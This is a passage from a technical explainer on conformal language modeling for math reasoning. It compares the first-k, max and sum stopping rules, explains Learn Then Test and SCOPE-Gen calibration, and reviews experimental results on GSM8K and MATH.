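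Papers use the name "First-K" for different methods. In *Conformal Language Modeling*, First-K has no rejection rule, so every chain drawn stays in the set. Shahrokhi, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Sets for Deep Generative Models via Reduction to Conformal Regression*, use "First-K" for a version with a rejection rule and "First-K (nr)" for the version without one. TorchCP, a software library that implements the method, has both a first_k and a first_k_no_mask option, and its documentation describes them in identical words.

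First-k can behave quite differently with and without rejection. Suppose a rejection rule drops chains that score below 0.71, and only the remaining chains count. Nothing changes on the easy problem. On the hard one, the rule drops the first and third chains, so the set doesn't reach three members until the fifth draw. The score is still a count, but likelihoods now affect it through the rejection rule, and the hard problem gets more samples. Plain first-k, which has no rejection rule, uses the same number of samples for every problem, whether easy or hard.

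### The coin-toss model

Suppose that each chain has the same probability p of being right, independently of the others. One chain fails with probability 1 − p, and k chains all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. To keep that at or below an error limit ε, the system needs

k ≥ log ε / log(1 − p)

samples, rounded up. With p = 0.4 and a 10% error limit, this gives log 0.1 / log 0.6 = 4.51, so five samples. Four would all fail 13% of the time (0.6⁴), and five would all fail 7.8% of the time (0.6⁵).

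Counting chains would be enough to reach the target if p were known and the same for every chain. Quach and colleagues call this a toy example because nobody knows p for a new problem. They also point out that a system can inspect each sample as it arrives, which may allow a better estimate than a count.

### When problems differ in difficulty

Now suppose p is 0.7 on half the problems and 0.1 on the other half. The average is still 0.4, so using it in the formula still gives five samples. The table shows how often all the samples fail.

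| Samples | p = 0.4 on every problem | p = 0.7 on half, 0.1 on half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 36% | 45% |
| 5 | 7.8% | 29.6% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 17.4% |
| 16 | 0.03% | 9.3% |

Five samples now miss the 10% limit by a wide margin, and it takes 16 to meet it. Nearly all the remaining failures are on hard problems. Using the average p never overestimates the failure rate, because for any mix of difficulties, the average of (1 − p)^k is at least as high as its value at the average p.

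Each failed sample also makes it more likely that the problem is hard. In this example, the first sample has a 40% chance of being right. The chance falls to 25% after one failure, 16% after two and about 10% after five. In *More Bang for the Buck*, Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026) apply this to cases where many problems share one budget and a program can check each answer. After a failed attempt, they move the problem to the back of the queue and try the next one. They prove that this solves more problems for the same number of attempts than finishing each problem in turn.

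That advice conflicts with max and sum, which draw extra chains where the scores are low. Someone who wants to solve as many problems as possible should leave the hard ones until later, but getting a reliable set for every problem may require the most samples where each one helps least.

The number of samples needed to meet a strict error limit depends on how many problems are very hard. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance that k samples all fail averages 1/(k + 1). A 10% limit then takes 9 samples and a 1% limit takes 99, while the coin-toss formula with the average p of 0.5 gives 4 and 7. An even spread is the simplest case of the Beta distribution, the family of curves that *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) uses to describe how difficulty varies.

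More generally, if the density of p near zero is proportional to p^(α − 1), the average failure rate eventually falls in proportion to k^(−α). Meir and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which α was usually below 1. At α = 0.5, halving the failure rate takes four times as many samples.

Real maths problems show this pattern. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, analysed repeated attempts by the Pythia family of open models at 128 problems from MATH. Within each problem, the failure rate fell exponentially with the number of attempts, k, as the coin-toss formula predicts. Averaged over the problems, it fell much more slowly, as a power of k, because a single attempt almost never succeeded on a small share of them. The formula therefore holds when each problem has its own p, but fails if the same p is used for all of them.

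One remedy is to estimate p separately for each problem. Shahrokhi and colleagues train a predictor that uses only the prompt, put its estimate into the coin-toss formula and then correct the result using labelled problems. With perfect estimates in the example above, the problems at p = 0.7 would need 2 samples each and those at p = 0.1 would need 22. The average would be 12 samples per problem, compared with 16 if every problem gets the same number.

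Max and sum use the chains themselves as evidence of a problem's difficulty. There is some reason to expect this to help, because Zhou and colleagues found that whole-chain scores ranked problems by difficulty better than they ranked chains within a problem.

### When samples share errors

Chains for the same problem often make the same mistake. If a confusing phrase misleads 80% of them, p is at most 0.2 for that problem, and the formula still holds with that value. This also explains how Shahrokhi and colleagues can treat the samples as independent given the problem, while Quach and colleagues say they are not independent. Separate draws from the same prompt are independent if p is known, but to someone who doesn't know p, each failure makes the next one more likely.

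Dependence is more serious when the chains are not separate draws. Suppose a system saves computation by writing one opening and branching five chains from it. The opening contains a fatal error 30% of the time, and otherwise each branch has a 4 in 7 chance of being right. Each chain is still right 40% of the time overall, so the coin-toss formula predicts that all five will fail 7.8% of the time. The actual figure is 31%, and extra branches cannot bring it below 30%.

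First-k gives all five branches full credit. Max and sum can also score a wrong opening highly, because they use only likelihoods, and a fluent opening can be likely even when it is wrong.

### Sum can act like a count or like max

The sum equals the number of chains times their average score, so if every chain scores close to s, a threshold of T works much like a count of T/s. All ten scores in the example lie between 0.69 and 0.93, so reaching a sum of 2.6 takes between 2.6 / 0.93 = 2.8 and 2.6 / 0.69 = 3.8 chains. Sum must therefore stop after three or four chains, whatever order the scores come in. With a threshold of 2.0, it would stop after three on both problems, just as first-k does.

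When chain scores differ by orders of magnitude, sum behaves more like max. In an example from Quach and colleagues, a model wrote reports on a chest X-ray until their total score reached a threshold of 0.000282. The first three reports scored 0.0000145, 0.0000198 and 0.00536. The third made up more than 99% of the total and ended the sampling. Max with the same threshold would also have stopped there.

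For another X-ray, the total after four reports was 0.000255, just short of the threshold, and a fifth report scoring 0.000469 took it over. Max would again have stopped at the same point. The third report in the first case passed the paper's automatic check, but none of the five in the second case did.

The choice of chain score does much to decide which way sum leans. Quach and colleagues also normalise for length, but they don't use the geometric mean. For a chain of n tokens, they compute

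exp(log P / ((5 + n) / 6)^0.6)

where P is the product of the token probabilities. The geometric mean would divide log P by n, which is a larger number for all but the shortest chains. Take two 100-token chains, one with a probability of 0.95 at every token and the other with 0.80. Their geometric means are 0.95 and 0.80, a ratio of 1.2. The formula above gives 0.40 and 0.018, a ratio of about 22. Sum would treat the two chains as nearly equal with the first score and would almost ignore the second chain with the other.

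This normalisation also leaves more of the length penalty in place. If each token has a probability of 0.95, the score falls from 0.40 for a 100-token chain to 0.29 for a 200-token chain. A sum threshold from one paper is therefore meaningless in a system that scores chains differently.

### Could the sum be a probability?

If each chain's score were the probability that the chain is right, the sum of the scores would be the expected number of right chains in the set, even when the chains share errors. It would not give the probability that at least one chain is right. For example, a set that is equally likely to contain ten right chains or none has an expected number of 5, but a 50% chance of containing at least one.

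For independent chains with probabilities p₁ … pₖ, the chance of at least one right chain is

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₖ)

TorchCP includes this formula as another set score, called "geometric". If all the probabilities are equal, it becomes the coin-toss model, where only the count matters. If they are all small, it is close to the sum. For example, probabilities of 0.05, 0.02 and 0.04 add up to 0.11, and the formula gives 0.106.

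Raw likelihoods are unsuitable inputs for the formula because they aren't probabilities of being right. The first two chains for the hard problem score 0.70 and 0.74, so the formula would give 1 − 0.30 × 0.26 = 0.92, or 92% confidence after only two chains. The chain scores would first need recalibrating on labelled problems, and even then errors shared between chains could make the result too high.

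Sum and max can both use raw likelihoods, because their scores are only compared with a threshold and don't have to be true probabilities. The inputs must be likelihoods rather than their logarithms. Logarithms of probabilities are negative, so their sum would fall with each added chain and never reach a positive threshold.

### Max depends on a single chain

Max stops at the first chain whose own score reaches the threshold. The other chains have no effect on the decision, so ten chains at 0.85 count for no more than one. Max therefore separates the two problems in the example more sharply than sum does, but its stopping point also depends on luck. If the chain scoring 0.93 had come first on the easy problem, max would have stopped after one sample instead of four.

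Under max, a single fluent wrong chain can therefore end the sampling. Suppose the second chain for the hard problem is wrong but scores 0.94 instead of 0.74. Max then stops after two chains. The running sum becomes 0.70, 1.64, 2.33 and 3.11, so sum still stops after four, and first-k still stops after three.

An unacceptable output can score higher than an acceptable one. Among the news summaries that Quach and colleagues print, an acceptable summary of an article on hormone therapy scored 0.51 and an unacceptable one scored 0.91. The set contained the acceptable summary because it happened to come first. If the order had been reversed, max with a threshold of 0.9 would have returned only the unacceptable one.

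Drawing more chains makes it more likely that a wrong one will push the max score above the threshold. Suppose 5% of a model's chains on a problem are wrong and score above the threshold, and the rest score below it. Ten independent draws then have about a 40% chance of including at least one of these high-scoring wrong chains.

Repetition inflates sum more than max. Three copies of a wrong chain scored at 0.87 add up to 2.61 and pass the threshold of 2.6, while max stays at 0.87. A rejection rule that drops near-duplicates prevents this, but it doesn't protect max from a single wrong chain that reads fluently.

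Recalibrating the chain scores with a strictly rising curve keeps them in the same order, so max makes the same decisions if its threshold goes through the same curve. Sum's decisions can change. Suppose a curve maps the easy problem's scores to about 0.60 and the hard problem's to about 0.15. With a threshold of 1.4, sum would still stop after three chains on the easy problem. On the hard problem, sum stopped after four chains with the raw scores, but all five recalibrated scores would add up to only about 0.75, so the budget would run out before sum reached the threshold.

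## Calibrating when to stop sampling

The earlier examples used invented thresholds, but a real system has to set them from labelled problems so that coverage stays above a chosen level on new ones. Quach and colleagues started from conformal prediction, a statistical method that gives guarantees of this kind without assuming that the model's probabilities are accurate.

### Conformal prediction on a short list

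Suppose a model gives a probability to each of the five options in a multiple-choice problem. An option's misfit is 1 minus its probability. To calibrate, the system records the misfit of the right option in each of 99 problems with known answers and uses the 90th smallest value as a threshold. For a new problem, it returns every option whose misfit is no higher than the threshold.

This set contains the right option with a probability of at least 90%. If the new problem comes from the same source as the other 99, the misfit of its right option is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This holds even if the model is poor, but the threshold will then be high and the lists long.

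Conformal prediction has to compare every possible output with the threshold. That is easy with five options, but a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can write 10⁵⁰⁰ different texts of 100 tokens, and sampling reaches only a few of them. Quach and colleagues' method, conformal language modeling, therefore calibrates the sampling procedure instead of a filter on all possible texts. In *Conformal Generative Modeling with Improved Sample Efficiency through Sequential Greedy Filtering*, Kladny, Schölkopf and Muehlebach (2024) point out that this method is not, strictly speaking, based on conformal prediction. Its guarantee comes from a related framework called Learn Then Test.

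### The sampling algorithm

The algorithm has three thresholds: a maximum text overlap λ₁, a minimum chain score λ₂ and a set score λ₃ at which to stop. It starts with an empty set and repeats these steps:

1. Draw a chain from the model.
2. If its chain score is below λ₂, drop it and go back to step 1.
3. If its overlap with any chain already in the set is above λ₁, drop it and go back to step 1.
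4. Add the chain to the set.
5. Compute the set score. If it is at least λ₃, stop and return the set. Otherwise, go back to step 1.

Sampling also ends when the budget runs out, and dropped chains count towards the budget. Quach and colleagues allowed 20 draws per problem.

They measured overlap with ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. If the texts have m and n words and the shared sequence has c, the overlap is 2c / (m + n).

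Here is one possible run on the pens problem, where the right answer is 15. It uses sum as the set score, with λ₁ = 0.85, λ₂ = 0.75 and λ₃ = 2.6. Every number and symbol counts as a word.

| Draw | Chain | Chain score | Decision | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A (answer 15) | 0.93 | Keep | 0.93 |
| 2 | D (answer 16) | 0.72 | Drop: score below 0.75 | 0.93 |
| 3 | C (answer 1) | 0.90 | Keep: overlap with A is 0.64 | 1.83 |
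| 4 | A again, word for word | 0.93 | Drop: overlap with A is 1 | 1.83 |
| 5 | B (answer 15) | 0.81 | Keep: worded differently | 2.64, so stop |

The run took five draws and returned three chains. The first draw was correct, so the other four were unnecessary, although the algorithm could not detect this.

### Two probabilities in one guarantee

Quach and colleagues prove a guarantee with two nested probabilities:

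P( P(the set contains a right answer, given the calibration problems) ≥ 1 − ε ) ≥ 1 − δ

The inner probability is over new problems, with the thresholds already fixed. An error limit ε of 0.2 means the sets contain a correct answer for at least 80% of new problems in the long run.

The outer probability is over the random sample of labelled problems used for calibration. These problems might happen to be unusually easy for the model, which would make the thresholds too lax. Setting δ to 0.05 means there is at most a 5% chance of drawing a sample that produces thresholds with true coverage below 80%. The guarantee doesn't limit how far below 80% the coverage could be in those cases.

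Ordinary conformal prediction gives a guarantee with a single probability, averaged over both new problems and random draws of the calibration set. Kladny and colleagues show that the two-part guarantee implies one of this kind, with an error limit of ε + δ − εδ, which is 0.24 when ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.05.

Both kinds of guarantee are averages over problems. If easy and hard problems are equally common, 98% coverage on the easy ones and 62% on the hard ones meets an 80% target, so a user with a hard problem may get much lower coverage than the target suggests. The guarantee also doesn't help choose a chain from the set. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) criticises prediction sets in general on this point, arguing that they are less useful when a system must return one answer or abstain.

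### Learn Then Test

For each combination of thresholds, Learn Then Test (Angelopoulos et al., 2021) tests the hypothesis that the true failure rate is above ε. A failure is a problem for which the returned set has no right answer. A combination passes only if the labelled problems give strong evidence against this hypothesis.

Suppose there are n labelled problems and the setting fails on f of them. The test computes the chance of seeing f or fewer failures if the true failure rate were exactly ε:

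p = P(Binomial(n, ε) ≤ f)

The setting passes if p is no higher than δ. With 100 problems and an error limit of 0.2, the values are:

| Failures out of 100 | p | Passes at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.006 | yes |
| 12 | 0.025 | yes |
| 13 | 0.047 | yes |
| 14 | 0.080 | no |
| 20 | 0.559 | no |

With 100 labelled problems, at most 13 failures are allowed, although 20 would match the 20% error limit exactly. The stricter cutoff guards against a setting passing by luck, and it moves closer to 20% as the number of labelled problems grows. The cutoff is 5 failures (10%) with 50 problems and about 178 (17.8%) with 1,000. With fewer than 14 problems, even a setting that never fails can't pass, because a setting with a 20% error rate would have a 0.8¹³ ≈ 0.055 chance of getting 13 problems right, which is above 0.05.

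A small calibration set also makes the test reject more good settings. With 100 problems and the 20% limit on the failure rate, a setting with a true failure rate of 10% passes 88% of the time, but one with a true rate of 15% passes only about 35% of the time.

### Testing many settings

Ten values for each of three thresholds give 1,000 settings. If each bad setting has up to a 5% chance of passing, some will probably pass. With 20 independent tests of settings right at the limit, the chance of at least one false pass is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The system then picks the passing setting that uses the least compute, which makes the problem worse because a lax setting that passes by chance is likely to use little compute.

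The simplest correction divides δ by the number of tests. For 1,000 settings, each p must be at most 0.00005. This cuts the number of allowed failures from 13 to 5 out of 100, so many good settings would not pass.

Quach and colleagues instead use Pareto Testing (Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues, 2023), which splits the labelled problems into two parts. The first part is used to measure each setting's failure rate and how much sampling it needs. Any setting that another one beats on both measures is discarded, and the rest are ranked from most to least likely to pass. The remaining settings are then tested in that order on the second part, stopping at the first one that fails.

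Every test can use the full 5% because a bad setting can pass only if the first bad one in the sequence passes, and the chance of that is at most 5%. The order must be fixed in advance, so the two parts must not share problems.

Suppose the second part has 100 problems and five settings, taken in the planned order, fail on 8, 10, 11, 14 and 12 of them. The first three pass and the fourth does not, so the procedure stops before testing the fifth, which would have passed on its own. The split also leaves fewer labelled problems for the final tests.

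The correction protects all the settings that pass at once, so the system can choose freely among them. Quach and colleagues pick the one with the lowest average of

0.5 × chains returned + 0.5 × share of draws made after the first right answer

The run on the pens problem would score 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 4/5 = 1.9.

### The guarantee holds for any set score

The binomial test uses only the number of failures, not how the set score was computed, so the guarantee holds for first-k, max, sum or even a random number, as long as the scoring rule was not fitted to the calibration problems.

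Building the sets takes more samples when the score is poor. If the score doesn't separate easy problems from hard ones, the stopping threshold has to be high enough for the hard ones, and the easy ones get samples they don't need. If even the highest threshold leaves too many failures, calibration finds no valid setting. First-k is also limited because its threshold can only change by whole chains. In the coin-toss example with p = 0.4, a 10% limit requires five chains, which all fail only 7.8% of the time, so the user gets more coverage than they asked for.

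Experiments support this division of labour. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, drew 20 responses to each question, scored them and kept those above a calibrated threshold. Removing parts of the scoring formula changed the average size of the sets but hardly affected coverage. Their question-answering datasets included no mathematics, and they used scores to rank individual responses rather than to decide when to stop, but the reasoning about validity is the same in both cases.

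### When no setting can pass

No threshold can recover a right answer that the model never wrote. If every chain within the budget is wrong, the problem is a failure under every setting. Li, Hu and colleagues use this to define a minimum achievable risk level:

(number of calibration problems with no right answer among the samples) / (n + 1)

Suppose a model finds no right answer to 12 of 100 calibration problems within its budget. The same paper states its guarantee for any error limit of at least 12/101, or about 0.119. But its threshold rule adds one to the number of failures, to allow for the new problem, so it finds no threshold when the limit is below 13/101, or about 0.129.

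| Requirement, with 12 of 100 problems out of reach | Lowest possible error limit |
|---|---|
| Minimum achievable risk | 0.119 |
| Threshold rule of Li, Hu and colleagues | 0.129 |
| Binomial test at 95% confidence | about 0.19 |

The threshold rule is less strict than the binomial test because it gives only the single-probability guarantee. At an error limit of 0.2, it would accept 19 failures in 100, compared with 13 for the binomial test.

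In experiments with five open models on six datasets, coverage typically missed its target when the error limit was below the minimum and met it otherwise. A larger budget lowered the minimum, but with diminishing returns, as expected from the earlier results on repeated sampling.

*Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026) explains why the calibration set has to include the 12 unsolved problems. If a setting fails on those 12 and on five others, its failure rate is 17 out of 100, or 17%. Leaving out the 12 would make it appear to be 5 out of 88, or 5.7%. That lower figure would be falsely reassuring, because new problems will include unsolvable ones too.

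The algorithm of Quach and colleagues abstains on every problem when no setting passes. Shahrokhi and colleagues ran it on MATH with GPT-4o-mini and a budget of 25 chains, and repeated the calibration 100 times. The model found a right answer within the budget for about 85% of problems. At an error limit of 0.15, calibration never succeeded. At 0.20, it succeeded in 8 of the 100 trials with max or sum, and at 0.25 it succeeded in 99.

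Shahrokhi and colleagues attribute the gap between the model's ability and the algorithm's results to the rejection rule, which can throw away right answers. The rule probably explains only a small part of the gap, since first-k without any rejection rule succeeded in 10 trials at 0.20, hardly more than the versions with one. The safety margin in the binomial test and the splitting of the labelled problems are more likely causes.

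### Rejection rules that discard right answers

Rejection does cause visible losses elsewhere in the same experiments. On GSM8K with an error limit of 0.4, first-k drew one chain per problem both with and without the rejection rule. Without the rule, coverage was 78%. With it, the average set held only 0.85 chains, so about 15% of problems got an empty set, and coverage fell to 67%. (The paper's table appears to have the columns for set size and number of samples the wrong way round, since a set can't contain more chains than the system drew.)

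Losing 11 points by dropping 15% of the chains means that roughly three quarters of the dropped chains were right. That is about the same share as among all chains, so the likelihood threshold barely separated right chains from wrong ones. The guarantee still held, because 67% is above the promised 60%. But the selection step favours small sets and used part of the permitted error to get them. A user who wants as much coverage as possible could fix the rejection thresholds in advance or give set size less weight.

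The duplicate check has a weakness specific to mathematics. Chains A and D are identical except that A ends "24 − 9 = 15" and D ends "24 − 9 = 16". They share 10 of 11 words, an overlap of 0.91, so with λ₁ = 0.85 the rule treats them as duplicates. If the wrong chain comes first and passes the quality check, the rule drops the right one. Two 150-word chains that differ only in the final number have an overlap of 0.993, so almost any useful threshold would merge them. Yet chains A and B both survive even though they give the same answer.

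ROUGE-L suits news summaries, where one changed word rarely matters. Shahrokhi and colleagues kept it for GSM8K and MATH, and it is not known how many right answers it removed there. Any such loss counts as a failure during calibration, so the guarantee still holds, but with more sampling or more abstention. Comparing the extracted final answers instead would avoid the problem, since a chain would be dropped only if another with the same answer stayed in the set. But this would change the meaning of sum, because each answer would contribute only one chain score, however many chains agreed on it.

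### New problems unlike the old ones

The guarantee assumes that the calibration problems and the new problems are independent draws from the same source. Suppose a setting fails on 5% of easy problems and 50% of hard ones. If 20% of the calibration problems are hard, the failure rate is 14%, below a limit of 20%. If half of the new problems are hard, it rises to 27.5%, and the algorithm can't detect this without fresh labels. Changing the model, prompt or sampling temperature can have the same effect, even if the problems stay the same.

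Quach and colleagues also exclude conversations in which each prompt depends on earlier ones. They suggest reweighting the calibration data could correct for some kinds of shift, but they don't test this.

The guarantee also depends on the program that checks the answers. It still holds if the checker is too strict, for example if it rejects 0.5 when the reference answer is 1/2, because true coverage can then only be higher than measured coverage. But a checker that accepts wrong answers makes coverage look better than it is.

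### SCOPE-Gen: sample first, filter later

Later methods have changed what gets calibrated. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) calibrates the sampling distribution by conditioning the model on responding from a high-confidence region. Kladny and colleagues' SCOPE-Gen still uses filters but applies them after sampling has finished.

SCOPE-Gen first draws chains until the score of the whole set passes a threshold. A diversity filter then starts from a random chain and repeatedly adds the one least similar to those already chosen, until the remaining chains are too similar to them. Finally, a quality filter takes chains from best to worst until their quality falls below a threshold. Each stage has one threshold and its own share of the labelled problems.

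For the final set to contain a right answer, sampling has to find one and both filters have to keep one. The probability is therefore a product of three terms, and each stage can be calibrated separately with ordinary conformal prediction. For an overall error limit of 0.2, the main version of the method divides the risk like this:

0.837 × 0.978 × 0.978 = 0.80

Most of the permitted error goes to sampling. Each filter may remove every correct answer in at most 2.2% of the cases where the previous stage had one. Calibration involves no grid search over settings and no correction for multiple testing.

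SCOPE-Gen also needs fewer correctness checks. The algorithm of Quach and colleagues generally needs the full budget of chains for each calibration problem, with a verdict on every one. SCOPE-Gen can stop at the first right answer. With 600 calibration examples, an error limit of 0.3 and sum as the set score, the results on chest X-ray reports were:

| | Quach and colleagues | SCOPE-Gen |
|---|---|---|
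| Checks per calibration example | 20 | 4.2 |
| Calibration time | 114 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| Average set size | 14.4 | 7.4 |
| Calibrations that failed | 24% | 20% |

The comparison somewhat favours SCOPE-Gen because the older algorithm had to meet a stricter condition. SCOPE-Gen gives only the single-probability guarantee, whereas Kladny and colleagues tuned the older algorithm so that its two-part guarantee implied the same overall error limit. On news summaries, SCOPE-Gen failed more often than the older algorithm, in 5.7% of calibrations against 2.3%.

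At each draw, Kladny and colleagues also add an amount to the set scores sum and max that grows with the number of draws, so that the score always reaches its threshold eventually. This would fix the earlier example, where max never reached its threshold on the hard problem. None of count, sum and max was best across all their experiments.

The SCOPE-Gen experiments did not include mathematics, where the method's main advantage would be smaller because a program can check a numerical answer with very little computation, whereas a radiologist's verdict on a report is expensive. SCOPE-Gen would still reduce the number of chains drawn during calibration. However, dividing the labelled problems among three stages makes each threshold less precise, and the filters remove chains only after the model has used computation to generate them.

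## What tests on maths problems found about the three rules

In 2023, Quach and colleagues ran the first tests of first-k, max and sum, using three tasks that involved no mathematics and up to 20 samples per input. A small model wrote reports on chest X-rays, T5-XL summarised news articles, and LLaMA-13B answered trivia questions from the TriviaQA collection, which have answers of a few words. A summary passed if its ROUGE-L overlap with a human summary was at least 0.35, and a trivia answer had to match a reference answer exactly.

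On TriviaQA, max and sum each produced sets less than half the size of first-k's, averaged over a range of error limits. On the two tasks with longer texts, first-k's sets were competitive in size, but max had the smallest share of samples drawn after the first acceptable one.

The set sizes depend partly on the rejection rule, which max and sum used but plain first-k did not. When Quach and colleagues added duplicate rejection to first-k, its sets became about as small as those of max and sum, but it still wasted more samples.

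### The comparison on GSM8K and MATH

Shahrokhi and colleagues adapted the original code and ran it on maths problems in 2025. They compared max, sum and two versions of first-k, one with the rejection rule and one without.

| | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 8B, Phi-2 | GPT-4o-mini, Gemma 2 27B |
| Sampling temperature | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Sampling budget per problem | 25 chains | 25 chains |
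| Calibration problems | 330 | 1,250 |
| Trials | 100 | 100 |

Each trial split the problems at random into calibration and test halves. A chain counted as correct if its answer exactly matched the reference answer. The calibration target was 95% confidence that the thresholds were valid.

The headings "Set Size" and "Number of Samples" appear to be swapped in the appendix tables. As printed, one TriviaQA row would mean that a set of 25 distinct answers was built from 1.69 samples. In the figures below, "Set Size" therefore means the number of chains drawn, and "Number of Samples" means the number returned.

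In some rows, max, sum and first-k with rejection all draw exactly one chain per problem but return only 0.85 chains on average. The published algorithm would draw again after rejecting a chain, so the code seems to check the stopping rule after rejected draws too.

### GPT-4o-mini on GSM8K

Calibration failed in every trial at error limits of 0.10 and 0.15. The results for higher limits are below. Averages for the chains include only the trials where calibration succeeded.

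| Error limit | Measure | First-k, no rejection | First-k, rejection | Max | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | Abstention | 82% | 88% | 91% | 91% |
| 0.25 | Abstention | 16% | 27% | 32% | 29% |
| | Chains drawn | 3.25 | 3.02 | 5.62 | 2.91 |
| | Chains returned | 3.25 | 2.16 | 2.05 | 1.97 |
| 0.30 | Abstention | 0% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| | Chains drawn | 1.18 | 1.18 | 1.71 | 1.17 |
| | Chains returned | 1.18 | 1.13 | 1.23 | 1.07 |
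| 0.35 | Abstention | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | Chains drawn | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.00 |
| | Chains returned | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.91 |

The abstention rates at 0.25 vary greatly across trials. For first-k with rejection, the mean is 27% and the standard deviation is 44 percentage points. In each trial, calibration either finds a valid setting for the whole test set or abstains on all of it, so any method that fails in 27 of 100 trials has that standard deviation. If the trials were independent, the uncertainty in the 27% would be about 4 points. It is probably larger, since every trial reshuffles the same 660 problems.

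The gaps between 27%, 29% and 32% are therefore too small to rank the three versions that use rejection. The 16% for first-k without rejection is more likely to reflect a real difference, because the same pattern appears with the other models. With Llama 3 8B at the same limit, first-k without rejection abstained in 37% of trials and the other versions in 44% to 55%. With Phi-2 at a limit of 0.35, it abstained in 9% and the others in 17% to 22%.

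At limits of 0.40 and above, max, sum and first-k with rejection all stop after one chain, so their identical results are not evidence that the rules are equally good. One chain from GPT-4o-mini is right on 78% of the problems, well above a 60% target.

There are several possible reasons why the differences are also small at 0.25 and 0.30, none of which Shahrokhi and colleagues tested:

- With most problems solved by the first chain, a stopping rule can affect only the remainder.
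- At a temperature of 0.2, further chains may be close copies of the first. In the trials that succeeded at 0.25, plain first-k drew 3.25 chains on average and covered about 80% of problems, only 2 points more than a single chain.
- The chain scores may be so similar that sum works almost like a count.

Low temperature can't be the whole explanation, because at the same temperature Llama 3 8B's coverage rose from 59% with about 3 chains to 77% with about 14.

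### Larger differences on MATH

MATH was harder for GPT-4o-mini, and the three rules gave clearly different results. Each cell in this table gives the average number of chains drawn, then the number returned.

| Error limit | Coverage | First-k, no rejection | First-k, rejection | Max | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 78% | 14.8 / 14.8 | 16.6 / 13.7 | 23.5 / 14.1 | 16.5 / 14.6 |
| 0.30 | 73% | 8.5 / 8.5 | 9.2 / 8.3 | 18.6 / 11.0 | 12.0 / 10.0 |
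| 0.35 | 68–69% | 5.5 / 5.5 | 5.7 / 5.4 | 14.4 / 9.1 | 9.6 / 6.9 |
| 0.40 | 63–65% | 3.9 / 3.9 | 3.9 / 3.8 | 10.9 / 7.1 | 7.9 / 4.9 |
| 0.45 | 59–61% | 3.0 / 3.0 | 3.0 / 2.9 | 8.1 / 5.2 | 6.2 / 3.6 |
| 0.50 | 53–55% | 2.0 / 2.0 | 2.0 / 2.0 | 5.7 / 3.5 | 4.8 / 2.5 |

At a limit of 0.30, all four versions covered 73% of problems. Plain first-k needed 8.5 chains, sum needed 12.0 and max needed 18.6. The standard deviations across trials were between 0.9 and 1.6 chains, so the gap between first-k and max is far too large to come from the random splits. At looser limits, max drew nearly three times as many chains as first-k.

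Max also returned larger sets than first-k from 0.30 upwards. The swapped headings don't affect this ranking, because max has the higher figure in both columns. With the headings corrected, the larger gap shows that max's main drawback is extra computation, rather than more chains for the user to read, as the printed headings would suggest.

The failure rate in the first-k column also falls slowly as more chains are sampled. It was 45% after 2 chains, 35% after 4, 27% after 8.5 and 22% after 15, so each doubling removed only about a fifth of the remaining failures. The coin-toss model, fitted to the 45% after two chains, would predict a failure rate well below 1% after 15. The actual rate fell more slowly because of the mixed difficulty described earlier.

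The weaker models on GSM8K gave similar results, again with chains drawn and then chains returned:

| Model | Error limit | First-k, no rejection | First-k, rejection | Max | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.30 | 13.7 / 13.7 | 16.2 / 11.4 | 23.5 / 11.0 | 23.0 / 11.2 |
| | 0.40 | 5.8 / 5.8 | 6.7 / 5.5 | 18.4 / 7.4 | 17.1 / 8.1 |
| | 0.50 | 3.0 / 3.0 | 3.2 / 3.0 | 8.8 / 4.6 | 6.1 / 4.9 |
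| Phi-2 | 0.40 | 7.7 / 7.7 | 9.0 / 7.4 | 16.3 / 8.1 | 11.5 / 8.1 |
| | 0.50 | 3.2 / 3.2 | 3.4 / 3.1 | 8.3 / 3.8 | 4.5 / 3.2 |

With Llama 3 8B at 0.30, max and sum returned smaller sets than plain first-k. But first-k with rejection returned sets within half a chain of theirs in size and drew about seven fewer chains per problem. The smaller sets thus seem to come from rejection, as in the 2023 tests, and the likelihood-based stopping rules mainly added computation.

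Gemma 2 27B provides no comparison on MATH. Calibration failed in every trial under every rule, even at a limit of 0.50.

### Max's earlier advantage

The 2023 finding that max wastes the fewest samples doesn't necessarily contradict these results, because the two papers measured different things. Shahrokhi and colleagues counted every sample, while the 2023 measure counts no samples as waste if a right answer never appears.

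In a hypothetical example, the first chain is right on an easy problem and all 20 are wrong on a hard one. First-k with a threshold of 8 wastes 7 of its 8 chains on the easy problem and, by this measure, none on the hard one. In the same example, max stops after 2 chains on the easy problem and runs to 20 on the hard one.

| | Average share wasted | Average chains drawn |
|---|---|---|
| First-k | 44% | 8 |
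| Max | 25% | 11 |

Max wins on the first measure but not on the second. On maths problems, it loses its advantage when the rules are compared by the total number of chains. Shahrokhi and colleagues did not report the share of draws wasted, so max could still be ahead on that measure.

Their version of the code did reproduce max's small sets on TriviaQA. With GPT-4o-mini at an error limit of 0.35, max returned 1.7 answers on average, compared with 2.9 for sum, 4.3 for first-k with rejection and 4.9 for first-k without rejection. The spreads were large, but Llama 3 8B gave a similar result. A fault in the code that affects max on every task is therefore unlikely to explain its poor results on maths problems.

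Results on code were closer to those on mathematics. On MBPP, a collection of short Python programming problems, Llama 3 8B at a limit of 0.50 drew 5.8 programs with max, 2.8 with sum and 2.0 with plain first-k. The three rules produced sets of about the same size.

### Why counting may work better on mathematics

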